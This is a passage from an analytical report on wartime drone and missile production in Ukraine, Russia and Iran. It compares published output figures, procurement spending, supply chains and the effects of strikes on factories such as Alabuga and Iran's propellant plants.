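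The original plan for 2026 now looks low. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* in mid-November that Ukraine has allocated around €30 billion to buy nine million drones. If all nine million arrive, the doubling time from 2025 will be about ten months instead of 15. Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects eight to nine million FPVs alone, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), but his figure is not official. The blogger Vernon, in *Fighting for Survival*, estimates almost seven million drones, though he may have relied on the official plan.

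The defence ministry came closest to a count on 11 October, but it gave growth rates without a total. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) reports that FPV deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, apparently that of the same period in 2025. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) presents this as a 370 per cent rise in production. A rise to 3.7 times is an increase of 270 per cent, and the figure covers only deliveries of one type of drone through one agency. The agency could have raised its deliveries partly by taking over purchases that brigades and charities used to make.

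The agency delivered 2.4 million FPVs in 2025. If half to three-quarters of them came by the end of September, 3.7 times as many in the first nine months of 2026 would be 4.4 to 6.7 million. The lower end is more likely, because the ministry also said that its FPV contracts for 2026 exceeded those for all of 2025 by only 54 per cent. If the 2025 contracts were about as large as that year's deliveries, the 2026 contracts cover around 3.7 million drones, and the rest of the deliveries would have to come from older contracts.

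In the same statement, the ministry said it had contracted for 300 per cent more drones of all types than in the whole of 2025. FPVs are the largest category, so the total could have quadrupled alongside a 54 per cent rise in FPVs only if orders for other types grew enormously. The ministry may have measured the two increases differently.

### From parts to the front line

A typical FPV drone weighs a few pounds and can fly 10 to 30 km. Its main parts are a carbon-fibre frame, four electric motors with propellers, a lithium-ion battery, a camera, a video transmitter, a radio receiver and a flight controller, the small computer that keeps the drone stable. Most of these parts come from commercial suppliers that also serve hobbyists and civilian drone makers, so a manufacturer can start without first building a plant to make them.

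Workers attach the motors and electronics to the frame, connect the wiring, load the software and test the drone. This takes trained people but little special tooling. The frame is already rigid when it arrives and fits on a workbench, so assembly doesn't require the large fixtures used to build a B-24. A company can double output by renting another room and hiring more assemblers, as long as it can get the parts.

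Early in the war, much of this work took place in home workshops. The army had too few drones, so volunteers raised money from the public and assembled their own. OSW notes that scattered workshops are harder for Russia to bomb and can tailor drones to particular units. The number of approved manufacturers also grew, from seven in 2022 to around 200 by early 2024.

A supplier to the state must get its drone model certified before brigades can order it online. Drones in stock arrive in nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). That excludes the time to import parts and assemble them. Units often modify the drones they receive. An attack drone also needs a warhead, which is a separate product with its own supply of explosives, so a count of airframes does not show how many drones are ready to use.

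After a strike, the unit submits evidence to a digital combat system, and specialists verify it. Confirmed strikes earn the unit points that it can exchange for more drones and other equipment. Since March 2026 the ministry has also used the results to rank drone models. The General Staff chooses what the agency buys based on this ranking and requests from units. A manufacturer can quickly lose orders if its drones stop working against new Russian jamming.

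Drone makers can respond quickly because, unlike Ford at Willow Run, they have little fixed tooling to replace. They can often switch to a different radio or camera and keep building at the same workbench.

The workshop method also has drawbacks. OSW counts more than 250 models in use in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the military branch created for drones in 2024, and quality varies widely. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Started 2026 With Record Anti-Shahed Drone Production* also reports that interceptors, which have to catch attacking drones in flight, required a different approach from the improvised assembly of early FPVs. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025, according to its security council. Missile production is slower still. Ukraine planned only hundreds of Neptune cruise missiles for 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine to Unleash Hundreds of Neptune Missiles and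 Over 1,000 Palyanytsia Drones*.

### What the state did

In 2022 the government found that its own rules were keeping companies out. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, said officials interviewed more than 80 manufacturers about what blocked them. The government then adopted about 20 laws and regulations that simplified approval, lifted taxes and duties on imported components and loosened controls on the ammunition market. It also raised the profit allowed on state contracts to 25 per cent; Fedorov put the figure in NATO countries at 17 per cent.

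The higher allowance probably helped attract new companies, much as better tax terms had persuaded American aircraft manufacturers to sign contracts in 1940. Together, Ukrainian drone makers lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022, then made net profits of 4.6 billion in 2023 and 13.8 billion in 2024. Those profits were about 10 and 14 per cent of revenue, well below the 25 per cent allowance, although the margins and the allowance are not strictly comparable.

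The government also provided far more money. Its drone budget for 2023 was 40 billion hryvnias, according to Odessa Journal's *The results of the Army of Drones for the year 2023* (2024). In 2024 it signed contracts worth 114 billion. In the first half of 2026, the procurement agency awarded 333.6 billion hryvnias (about $7.5 billion), twice as much as a year earlier, according to Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026).

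Some of the money went directly to brigades, which know what they need. By June 2025 they were receiving 2.5 billion hryvnias a month to buy their own drones. Not all of them could spend it, because many had no procurement specialists. That summer the ministry launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where a brigade chooses the drones and the agency handles the contract, payment and delivery.

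DOT-Chain Defence has supplied 20 per cent of the agency's drones since July 2025, according to Ukrinform's *DOT-Chain Defence забезпечує постачання 20% безпілотників від Агенції оборонних закупівель* (2026). The marketplace delivered 200,000 drones in 2025. Ukrinform's *Військо від початку року отримало понад мільйон дронів та іншої техніки* (2026) reports that it delivered over a million drones and other items in 2026 by mid-September. If nearly all of those items were drones, the agency has supplied about six million drones through all channels since July 2025. Perhaps 1.5 million of them came in 2025 and around 4.5 million in 2026 by early autumn. This rough check supports the lower end of the earlier range.

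In December 2024 the government made its simplified purchasing procedure permanent, but in the same month it added requirements for certificates and expert assessments. OSW reports that the new requirements delayed urgent purchases and gave officials more opportunity to demand bribes. Most drone contracts are secret, and several corruption cases have reportedly involved senior officials.

### Money as the limit

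According to Ukraine's security council, companies could make more than eight million FPVs a year at the start of 2026. They had delivered three million in 2025, so if that figure is right, well over half of their capacity was idle. The ministry doubled its spending in the first half of 2026, and deliveries then rose several-fold. Manufacturers could hardly have increased deliveries so quickly if they had needed new plants, which suggests that at least some of the claimed idle capacity was real and that the state had lacked the money to use it.

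Short contracts made the shortage of money worse. A manufacturer that doesn't know whether the state will order again next quarter has little reason to stock motors or train more assemblers. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone production soars, creating sky army ten times bigger* (2025) reports that many Ukrainian defence firms still lacked long-term contracts. In October 2026 the new defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, said that more predictable orders now let manufacturers plan production and buy components in advance.

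Foreign governments provide a growing share of the money, and it can arrive slowly. The Kyiv Independent reported in October that €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of 2026 was still unused. So by then, part of the difficulty was releasing and spending money donors had already promised.

More money also doesn't buy proportionately more drones. Ukraine's contracts in 2024 averaged about 71,000 hryvnias (around $1,700) a drone. The €30 billion for nine million drones in 2026 is about €3,300 each, roughly twice as much. Most of the difference is probably due to a larger share of long-range drones and interceptors, but parts have also become more expensive. When the world price of optical fibre jumped, the government had to let manufacturers adjust their prices to maintain the supply of fibre-controlled drones.

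### Dependence on Chinese parts

Umerov said that 96.2 per cent of the drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024 were made in Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024). This is hard to reconcile with customs data showing that Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China that year. Civilians may have bought some of the imports, or officials may have counted imported drones as domestic after Ukrainian firms modified them.

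"Ukrainian-made" mostly means assembled in Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press, domestic manufacturers cover 70 per cent of the need for control radios and 55 per cent for analogue video transmitters, but only 25 per cent for flight controllers and 14 per cent for electric motors and thermal cameras. China is the main foreign source of parts and makes about 90 per cent of the optical fibre on the market.

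Every drone needs motors, so the slowest-input rule gives a rough limit on production without imports. If all motor imports had stopped in 2025, Ukrainian factories could have supplied enough motors for about 420,000 FPVs, or 14 per cent of three million. Stocks would have helped for a while, and domestic motor makers could have expanded, though they may also need imported materials.

OSW thinks China is unlikely to cut Ukraine off completely. Zelensky said in May 2025 that China had stopped selling drones to Ukraine and the EU, but customs data did not show a stop. Many Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries, especially Poland, whose drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. China would have to restrict exports to much of the world to close every route. It could still slow Ukrainian production with smaller measures, such as delays or limits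 on a single part.

### What the drones achieved

Ukraine came to depend on drones partly because it ran out of shells. In early 2024 promised European deliveries failed to arrive and American aid had stopped, so the army switched from artillery to drones as its main weapon against Russian attacks, according to Kyiv Post. By 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credited drones with more than 90 per cent of the enemy targets hit (*The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets*, 2026).

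Even so, units were short of drones. OSW estimated in late 2025 that one brigade used several hundred FPVs a month but needed around 2,500. The three million delivered that year average 250,000 a month, enough to fully supply 100 brigades. If brigades received so few, many drones must have gone to specialised drone units, training or storage, or the estimate was already out of date.

Many of the drones that reached the front did not hit anything. One estimate cited by OSW is that jamming, which breaks the radio link between pilot and drone, stopped up to 75 per cent of all drones on both sides in 2024. OSW also reports that Ukrainian accuracy rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. These figures can't both be shares of all drones launched. If jamming stopped 75 per cent and the accuracy figure covers only the drones that escaped it, about 18 per cent of all drones hit their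 targets. That is just below the range in another estimate, that 20 to 40 per cent of FPV strikes destroyed their target.

Drones can get around jamming in two main ways. The first is to trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, which makes the drone immune to jamming but heavier and more expensive. Russia was the first to adopt fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and they helped Russian forces push Ukraine out of the Kursk region in 2025. Ukrainian designers put more effort into the second, software that recognises a target and guides the drone over the last few hundred metres without a radio link, though a human still decided to strike. OSW judged in 2025 that the software was not yet reliable enough for wide use, partly because of poor video.

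The ministry's own count of verified strikes rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to 252,460 in August, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026). It then almost levelled off, reaching 257,264 in October. The total to the end of October was about 1.9 million. If drones arrived at a rate of seven to nine million a year, there was one verified strike for every three or four drones. This ratio is rough, because some drones are reusable and a single target can take several. Units also earn equipment for strikes, which gives them a reason to claim as many as the verifiers will accept.

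The levelling-off may mean that the supply of drones was no longer the limit. The limit may have been pilots, because nearly every FPV needs a trained person to fly it and Ukraine is short of soldiers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's drone production capabilities have grown 100-fold since start of invasion* (2024) reports that the government's main drone programme had trained 20,000 operators by February 2024. Nine million drones a year would be 450 for each of them. Ukraine has trained more since then, but skill also matters, and Vernon estimates that the best units and drones get almost ten times the results of the worst. Bad weather, better jamming or fewer exposed Russian targets could also explain the figures.

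Drones have made ground attacks very dangerous. Both armies have pulled tanks and artillery several kilometres back from the front. Russian assault groups used to have dozens of soldiers and now often have only a few. According to Ukrainian military sources cited by OSW, about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that used to need dozens of soldiers in trenches.

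Drones have helped Ukraine hold most of its line against a larger army but have not won the war. Russia has FPV drones in similar numbers and planned to make 7.3 million in 2026, according to Ukrainian intelligence reported by Hromadske. In November 2026 Western intelligence officials expected Russia to keep fighting through the winter, according to UNITED24 Media's *Putin Prepares for Another Winter of War Despite Russia’s Economic Strains*.

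## Russia's drone factories

The long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities are very different from FPVs. The Geran-2, for years the main type, is Russia's version of Iran's Shahed-136. It is a propeller-driven aircraft about 3.5 metres long that can fly more than 1,000 km and explodes when it hits its target. Russia makes most of its Gerans at one site, the Alabuga Special Economic Zone in Tatarstan, about 1,200 km from Ukrainian positions.

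### From Iranian imports to a Russian plant

Iran was already producing the Shahed drone, so Russia did not have to design it. Russian forces began launching imported Shaheds in September 2022, and by the end of that year the two governments had agreed to make them in Russia. Documents leaked in 2023 from the plant at Alabuga describe a plan with three stages. Workers would first reassemble drones that Iran had shipped in pieces, then make the airframes themselves and fit Iranian engines and electronics, and finally build the drones with little Iranian help. The goal was 6,000 drones by September 2025.

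Production at Alabuga began within about a year of the agreement. In a satellite image from 27 November 2023, snow had melted from the roofs of the two main production buildings but still covered the rest of the site. This suggested that both buildings were operating, with critical help from Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory*. By September 2024, more workshops at Alabuga were making components, according to *Imagery Update* (Albright and Faragasso, 2024).

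Alabuga began production sooner than a typical wartime American aircraft plant, but two of its buildings were already under construction in late 2021, before the invasion (CSIS, 2026).

Published figures for monthly output don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Drones a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Early production | about 300 | Geran-2 |
| 2024 | about 1,000 | State order for Shahed-type drones, averaged over the year |
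| May 2025 | over 3,000 | Geran-2 |
| September 2025 | 2,700 | Capacity for Geran-2, without decoys |
| Early 2026 | over 5,500 | Reported output at Alabuga |
| August 2026 | 11,000 | Plan for all types, including decoys |
| October 2026 | about 10,000 | Estimated output of all types, including decoys and reconnaissance drones |

The figures of 300 and 3,000 come from The Economist, as relayed in Defence affair analysis' *Satellite Images Reveal Massive Expansion of Russian ‘Kamikaze’ Drone Factory* (2025). CSIS is the source for early 2026. The others come from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, as reported in Ukrinform's *Russia increases its defense procurement for various types of Shahed drones* (2026), Euromaidan Press' *Russia can produce up to 2700 Shaheds per month*, Levytska's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals Russia's plans to produce Geran and other attack drones* (2026),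 and UA.News' *Russia produces about 110 ballistic missiles each month*. HUR may know more about Russian production than any other public source, but Ukraine has a reason to stress the threat because it is asking allies for air defences.

HUR's estimate for October 2026 includes about 4,000 jet-powered Gerans and 2,000 Geran-2s, up from 2,700 Geran-2s in September 2025. At that rate, output of armed Gerans doubles about every 11 months, close to the rate for Ukraine's total drone output.

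### Whether Russia met its plan for 2026

In May 2026 HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, said Russia planned to make 110,000 long-range drones that year, about 60,000 strike drones and 50,000 decoys. *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily* (Litnarovych, 2026) also reports that output could rise from about 142 drones a day in January to 455 in December. The daily figures are a projection by the news site Defense Express, although the article's headline credits Ukrainian intelligence.

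Defense Express seems to have assumed that daily output would rise steadily from 142 to 455 drones during 2026, so that the year's total matched the plan. The average is 298.5 a day, which gives about 109,000 drones over 365 days. The starting figure is doubtful, because the plan was about 40 per cent above 2025 output, which implies that Russia made roughly 79,000 drones in 2025, or 215 a day. Starting 2026 at 142 a day would mean that output had suddenly fallen by a third. It would also be below the average of 166 drones a day that Russia launched in December 2025 (Anokhin 2026, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*).

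In January 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, put output far higher, at 404 drones a day, and said Russia's goal was 1,000, according to Reuters' *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026). At 404 a day, Russia would have completed the year's plan by the end of September. HUR's October estimate works out to about 320 a day, so Syrskyi's figure was probably too high or covered more types of drone.

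According to HUR, Russia had reached its monthly target of about 10,000 drones by October. It will probably still fall somewhat short of its plan to make 110,000 over the whole year. If it makes 10,000 a month from August to December, it would have needed to average almost 8,600 a month from January to July. Alabuga was reportedly making 5,500 a month early in the year. Other plants add to that, but Russia cut production in July while it refitted its lines.

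*Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 5,984 Russian long-range drones launched in October and 6,421 in November, probably including few decoys. These totals are close to HUR's estimate of 6,000 Gerans a month, but they don't confirm the other 4,000 drones in the estimate, which would be decoys and reconnaissance types. Russia may be storing those drones or using them in ways the count misses, or HUR's estimate may be too high.

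The jet-powered share is also uncertain. Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones in November, well below the 4,000 that HUR thinks it makes each month. Life.ru's *Киев заговорил о 10 тысячах российских дронов* relays an estimate of 2,000 a month from Ukrainian military sources. Russia could be storing some of the new drones for its largest raids, which use 600 to 1,000 at once, or three to five days of Geran output. But HUR put the stock at 6,200 Gerans in August, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's HUR reveals size of Russia's Geran attack drone stockpile*, and gave the same number in October. Either launches had kept pace with production or HUR was repeating an old figure.

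### Workers, engines and electronics

Alabuga has grown from two buildings to as many as 116, and CSIS estimates that its finished housing could hold about 20,000 workers. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) counts another 244 accommodation buildings under construction.

The plant has filled many of these jobs with people who had few other options or did not know what the work was. It recruits teenagers from Russia and Central Asia, according to ISW (2025). The Alabuga Start programme offers young women abroad an education or a job in hospitality, then puts them to work in the plant. Britain has sanctioned people and organisations linked to the programme, according to NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show*. North Korea has reportedly supplied up to 12,000 workers and engineers. Like Boeing's wartime workforce, most of these recruits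 presumably arrived with no experience of building aircraft.

How much of a Geran is Russian is less clear. A Western intelligence source told CNN in August 2025 that about 90 per cent of production stages took place at Alabuga or elsewhere in Russia. The share of parts made in Russia could be lower, because fitting a Chinese engine to a Russian airframe would count as a Russian stage. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of parts.

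Sanctions have not cut off Russia's supply of drone parts, mainly because China does not enforce them. Trains bring microchips, metal alloys and engines from China to Alabuga, according to The i Paper. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says in Channel 24's *Понад 3000 реактивних дронів на місяць* that jam-resistant antennas, servos, cameras and modems also come from China. Centrum.cz's *Rusko obehnalo továrnu na Gerany frontovou obranou* identifies Xingkai Technology as one modem supplier, and says the company did not object when investigative journalists told it the Russian army was the end user. American and European components still reach Russian weapons through intermediaries.

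Jet engines may now be the slowest input to scale up. Ukraine's cheap interceptors had become good at catching the Geran-2, which cruises at about 180 km/h, so Russia turned to jet-powered models that fly two or three times as fast. Russia went from experimental jet drones to 3,000 a month in about two and a half years, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. To reach that rate, it dropped its first jet model, the Geran-3, and used some of that model's components in the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Life.ru's Ukrainian sources say further growth depends partly on engine supply.

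Russia is trying to reduce this dependence. Beskrestnov says it has copied a Chinese jet engine and fits the copy to another weapon, the Banderol, while Centrum.cz reports that the Geran-4 already uses a copy. Beskrestnov expects Russia to keep buying from China as long as that is cheaper. The copy would then mainly protect Russia if China used its position as supplier to dictate terms.

### Ukrainian strikes

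Ukraine first hit Alabuga on 2 April 2024 and attacked it again in April and June 2025. None of these strikes is known to have done major damage, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification* judges that the attack of 23 April 2025 failed. The plant's site still grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026).

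The plant's simple tooling helps protect it, as do distance and air defences. Marc DeVore of the University of St Andrews told The i Paper that workers make the drones with many individual fibreglass moulds. A single strike could therefore destroy little critical equipment, and Ukraine would have to hit the plant fairly regularly to disrupt production.

The attacks did force Russia to spend more on defence. Satellite images show 33 defensive positions around Alabuga in October 2026, up from 19 in February. Most of the earlier ones were small posts with heavy machine guns, while the new ones include Pantsir and Tor missile systems. These systems cannot protect other targets while they guard the plant.

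Ukraine has had more visible success closer to the front. In August 2026 an analyst using satellite images found that Ukrainian forces had hit three underground stores for Geran and Gerbera warheads and fuel in Russia's Bryansk region. Ukraine's General Staff claims that its forces destroyed a Geran store and launch site in the same region on 28–29 October, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces' October strikes targeted Russia's missile program*. Launches still rose by 7 per cent in November, though they might have risen more without the strikes.

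### Small drones

Estimates of Russia's small-drone output vary widely. President Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. In spring 2025, Ukraine's foreign intelligence service expected Russia to make about two million FPVs that year. A year later, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026), Ukraine's General Staff said Russia planned to make more than seven million in 2026, three million more than in 2025. That implies about four million in 2025, twice the earlier forecast. If both General Staff figures are right, output would double in about 15 months, the same rate as in Ukraine's original plan for 2026.

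As in Ukraine, volunteers and small workshops supplied many of Russia's first FPVs, largely from Chinese parts. The state has since become a much bigger customer. It has extended tax benefits to some makers of tactical drones and set up a separate drone force. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* puts the force at 80,000 people, with a plan to reach 165,500 in 2026. Russia also planned 7.8 million drone warheads for 2026, slightly more than the number of FPVs it planned, according to UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*.

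### One large plant or many small firms

Licensing the Shahed saved Russia years of development and let it put its money and factory recruits into a single product. Long runs of one design suit an inexperienced workforce and give a plant the most chance to become more efficient with experience. Ukraine's many firms had to find their own designs and customers, but they could all start at once, and the army could drop the models that failed.

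Ukraine's approach has also produced long-range drones in large numbers. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November 2026 and more than 122,000 since January, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Owl Insight considers the ministry's data heavily manipulated, and the total probably includes many short-range drones, because the ministry most often names border regions. But even half the November claim would exceed the 6,421 drones Russia launched that month. This comparison covers only numbers, and a Geran may carry a larger warhead than many of the Ukrainian drones.

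Russia's main risk is that its drone production depends so heavily on one site, Alabuga. Alabuga manages purchasing and recruitment for the whole production chain as well as final assembly, and a related company makes carbon fibre for the airframes. A successful campaign against the site could therefore stop much more than one assembly line. Losing any single plant would do less harm to Ukraine, but its forces have to cope with hundreds of drone models of uneven quality.

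Large plants can also be slower to change products, though Alabuga has handled such a change fairly well. Its output fell in July 2026 while it refitted its lines for jet drones, but HUR expected record production the following month. Germany's change of aircraft models in the late 1930s held back output for much longer, but the Geran is far simpler and needs less fixed tooling.

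## Iran's drones and missiles under sanctions

Iran had about 3,000 ballistic missiles when Israel attacked in June 2025, according to an Israeli estimate in Iran Watch's *Iran's Missile Milestones* (2026). It also had enough drones to launch more than 1,000 at Israel in 12 days. Iran had spent four decades building this arsenal, with little precision industry and few governments willing to sell it weapons.

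Iran turned to missiles because it could not maintain its air force. Under the shah, it had more than 400 combat aircraft, but after the 1979 revolution it lost most of its access to Western spare parts and training, according to USIP's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*. When Iraq invaded in 1980 and later fired missiles at Iranian cities, Iran had little to strike back with.

### From Libyan Scuds to Iranian designs

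In December 1984 Libya sent Iran eight Scud-Bs, Soviet-designed missiles with a range of about 300 km. Iran Watch counts 26 from Libya in total and about 100 from North Korea in 1987. The Atlantic Council's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Inventory* gives about 20 from Libya, at least 12 from Syria, and 200 to 300 from North Korea by 1992. Iran fired many of its Scuds at Iraq before the war ended in 1988.

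Iran kept two of the Libyan missiles to copy, according to Iran International, and based its own version, the Shahab-1, on them. It also helped pay for North Korea's missile programme in return for technology, and North Korean specialists came to Iran to teach production. An American official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran’s Ballistic Missile Program* said the usual sequence was to buy whole missiles, then buy kits, then learn to make the missiles.

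Iran's drones date from the same war. In 1985 Iran began flying small drones over Iraqi trenches to take pictures, and it may have used another type as a flying bomb before the war ended.

The table shows how long Iran took to get from a first example or test to a later stage of production.

| Weapon | Starting point | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahab-1 (Scud-B copy) | First Scuds arrive, December 1984 | First production line, 1993 or 1994 | about 9 years |
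| Shahab-3, range about 1,300 km | First test, July 1998 | Over 100 delivered, December 2008 | about 10 years |
| Fateh-110, solid fuel, range at least 200 km | First successful flight, May 2001 | Plant opens, September 2002 | 16 months |
| Soumar cruise missile | Iran acquires Soviet-designed Kh-55s, 2001 | Iran unveils its copy, March 2015 | about 14 years |
| Mohajer-6 drone | Iran unveils it, April 2016 | Iran announces mass production, February 2018 | 22 months |

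The Shahab-3 gives the best measure of how long Iran took to go from a prototype to production in quantity, because its milestone is the only one given as a number of missiles. The short intervals are less impressive than they look, partly because Iran already had experience with solid-fuel rockets, which it had been making since the 1980s, when it developed the Fateh-110. "Mass production" can also refer to very few weapons. When Iran announced mass production of the Mohajer-6, it had made ten of the drones for the Revolutionary Guards' ground forces.

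Iran took even longer to produce attack drones in quantity. Leaked documents from a Russian delegation's visit in November 2022 put Iran's capacity at about 500 Shahed-136 airframes a year, according to CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*. The visit came 37 years after Iran's first drones, although the Shahed is a much newer design.

### Making weapons without a precision industry

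Iran's first ballistic missiles were too inaccurate to be useful against an airfield but could hit a large city. A Scud-B lands within about a kilometre of its target at a range of 300 km, and the Wisconsin Project puts the early Shahab-3's accuracy at three kilometres or worse at 1,300 km. Iran could therefore build a deterrent first and improve the guidance later. The guidance had improved a good deal by October 2024, when at least 30 of the roughly 180 missiles Iran fired at Israel hit a single airbase.

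The Shahed is also deliberately simple to make. Iran copied at least two European engines for its drones instead of designing its own. CSIS finds that Iran still imports spark plugs, bearings, navigation sensors and microelectronics, and that many of the electronics are Western products that arrive through China. The Russian visitors saw casting equipment from China, assembly-line equipment from South Korea and China, and machine tools from China, Germany and Taiwan. Iran makes most of the airframe and engine, but a shortage of imported sensors could still stop production.

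Much of this equipment has come through intermediaries. In 2024, 95 per cent of the United Arab Emirates' direct non-oil exports to Iran were re-exports of goods from other countries. Most of that trade was probably civilian, but it offered cover for military purchases. Front companies are also easy to replace. The United States indicted Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman, in 2009 for alleged sales of missile parts to Iran, and in 2014 a US official still called him a major supplier.

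Suppliers also used gaps in the rules. Solid rocket propellant needs ammonium perchlorate, which UN sanctions restrict by name. Chinese companies instead shipped sodium perchlorate, which Iran can convert into ammonium perchlorate. Ynet's *Fueled by China* relays a CNN report that Iran received about 2,000 tons in the weeks after the UN reimposed sanctions in September 2025, enough for about 500 missiles.

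Iran's claims of self-sufficiency deserve some doubt. In January 2000 it commissioned production lines for propellant ingredients, including aluminium powder, but ten years later Singapore intercepted 18 tons of aluminium powder on its way to Iran, enough for about 100 tons of propellant. Buying in secret is also dangerous. In April 2025, badly stored sodium perchlorate exploded at the port of Bandar Abbas, killing about 70 people.

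Iran protected its industry by spreading it out and putting part of it underground. *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 2)* (Nadimi, 2026) describes drone production spread across small workshops, university laboratories and front companies. The leaked documents claim that every drone plant has two replacement sites. The missile force stores and assembles many of its weapons in tunnels, but making large solid-fuel motors requires big, specialised buildings that satellites can find.

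### Stocks and monthly output

Estimates of Iran's stock of ballistic missiles and its monthly output vary widely.

| Date | Ballistic missiles held | Output a month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June 2025 war | 2,700 to 3,000 | 50 (US estimate) to 240 (Israeli estimate) |
| After the June 2025 war | 1,300 to 1,500 | – |
| February 2026 | about 2,500 | about 100 |
| November 2026 | at least 1,700 | about 50 |

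The stock figures from before June 2025 come from Iran Watch and Ynet. The lowest figure from after the June 2025 war comes from the Jerusalem Post, as relayed by the pro-Iranian Al-Ahed News in *Iran’s Rapid Military Recovery Rattles US and “Israeli” Officials After Failed Aggression*. The 2026 output figures are Western intelligence estimates that Bloomberg reported, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*.

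The American and Israeli estimates for early 2025 differ by a factor of almost five, and Parkin, in *Always Be Casting*, offers a convincing explanation. The slowest step in making the missile is curing the propellant, which takes place in heated casting pits. Parkin counted the pits in satellite photographs taken while the buildings were under construction, then calculated

motors per month = number of pits × 31 / days of curing

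With 44 pits and ten days of curing, Iran could make about 136 motors a month (44 × 31 / 10). With a few more pits and faster curing, it could make up to 217 a month, and adding liquid-fuel missiles brings the total close to the Israeli figure. But many of these pits belonged to new buildings at Shahroud, in north-eastern Iran, where the latest construction began only in 2024. Without those pits, and with slower curing, Parkin estimates 62 to 95 motors a month.

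The Israeli figure therefore looks like future capacity, and the American one like actual output, which could be below capacity because ingredients are short or Iran has decided to save money. The curing times are Parkin's weakest assumption, because they come mostly from laboratory tests on small samples. If Iran cures two motors in each pit, its capacity is twice as high.

Drone output is harder to estimate. The 2022 figure of 500 airframes a year must soon have been out of date, because Bloomberg estimates that Iran fired over 4,900 Shahed-type drones between late February and mid-November 2026, nearly ten years of production at that rate. Output had probably risen several-fold by 2025, but there seems to be no reliable public figure.

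### Recovery after June 2025

In October 2024, Israel bombed 12 planetary mixers, heavy industrial machines that blend the thick propellant before workers pour it. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Israel again concentrated on mixing, and also hit plants for guidance equipment and carbon fibre. Israel's foreign ministry said its strikes had destroyed about 1,000 missiles and 250 launchers, according to JNS's *Iran’s missile arsenal already approaching pre-June levels*. Iran fired more than 550 missiles. Subtracting the missiles destroyed and fired from 3,000 leaves about 1,450, which fits the estimates in the table.

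Israel left Iran's newest and largest set of casting pits, at Shahroud, largely undamaged, although Prime Minister Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed Iran's missile industry. By September, Iran was repairing Shahroud and another plant, Parchin, but still lacked mixers. Sam Lair, who studied the sites, said in PBS's *Iran begins rebuilding missile sites but key component is missing* that production could restart if Iran got new mixers. Israel National News reported that some mixers left China but never reached Iran.

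The missing mixers may have slowed Iran's missile production, but they did not stop it. On 8 December a senior Israeli officer told parliament that Iran was again making ballistic missiles on a large scale, less than six months after the war. Western diplomats said it was using older manufacturing methods, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, December 9, 2025* (2025).

If Iran's stock rose from 1,500 missiles in late June 2025 to 2,500 by the end of February 2026, it grew by about 125 a month. That is a little above the estimated output of 100 a month before the 2026 war and well above the American estimate for early 2025. Iran may have recovered some missiles from blocked tunnels, or the earlier estimates may have been too low. Even so, Iran seems to have returned to roughly its earlier production rate within about six months. That is much faster than building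 a new plant, largely because the pits, most of the buildings and presumably most of the staff had survived.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, and they stopped attacking Iran's missile and drone industries in April. By then, strikes since 2024 had targeted more than 40 sites in the ballistic missile industry, almost 20 in the cruise missile industry and more than 20 in the drone industry, according to War on the Rocks' *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*. The strikes also hit suppliers of explosives, engines, steel and carbon fibre, and universities that helped design the weapons.

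The Pentagon claimed to have destroyed up to 90 per cent of Iran's industrial base for drones, missiles and ships. In April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Iran could not replace its missiles. But Mint's *Iran Is Producing Ballistic Missiles Again*, a Wall Street Journal report from September, quotes a US official who thought Iran had probably resumed production at a low rate after mid-June, about two months after the April ceasefire. By November Iran was making about 50 missiles a month, half its prewar rate.

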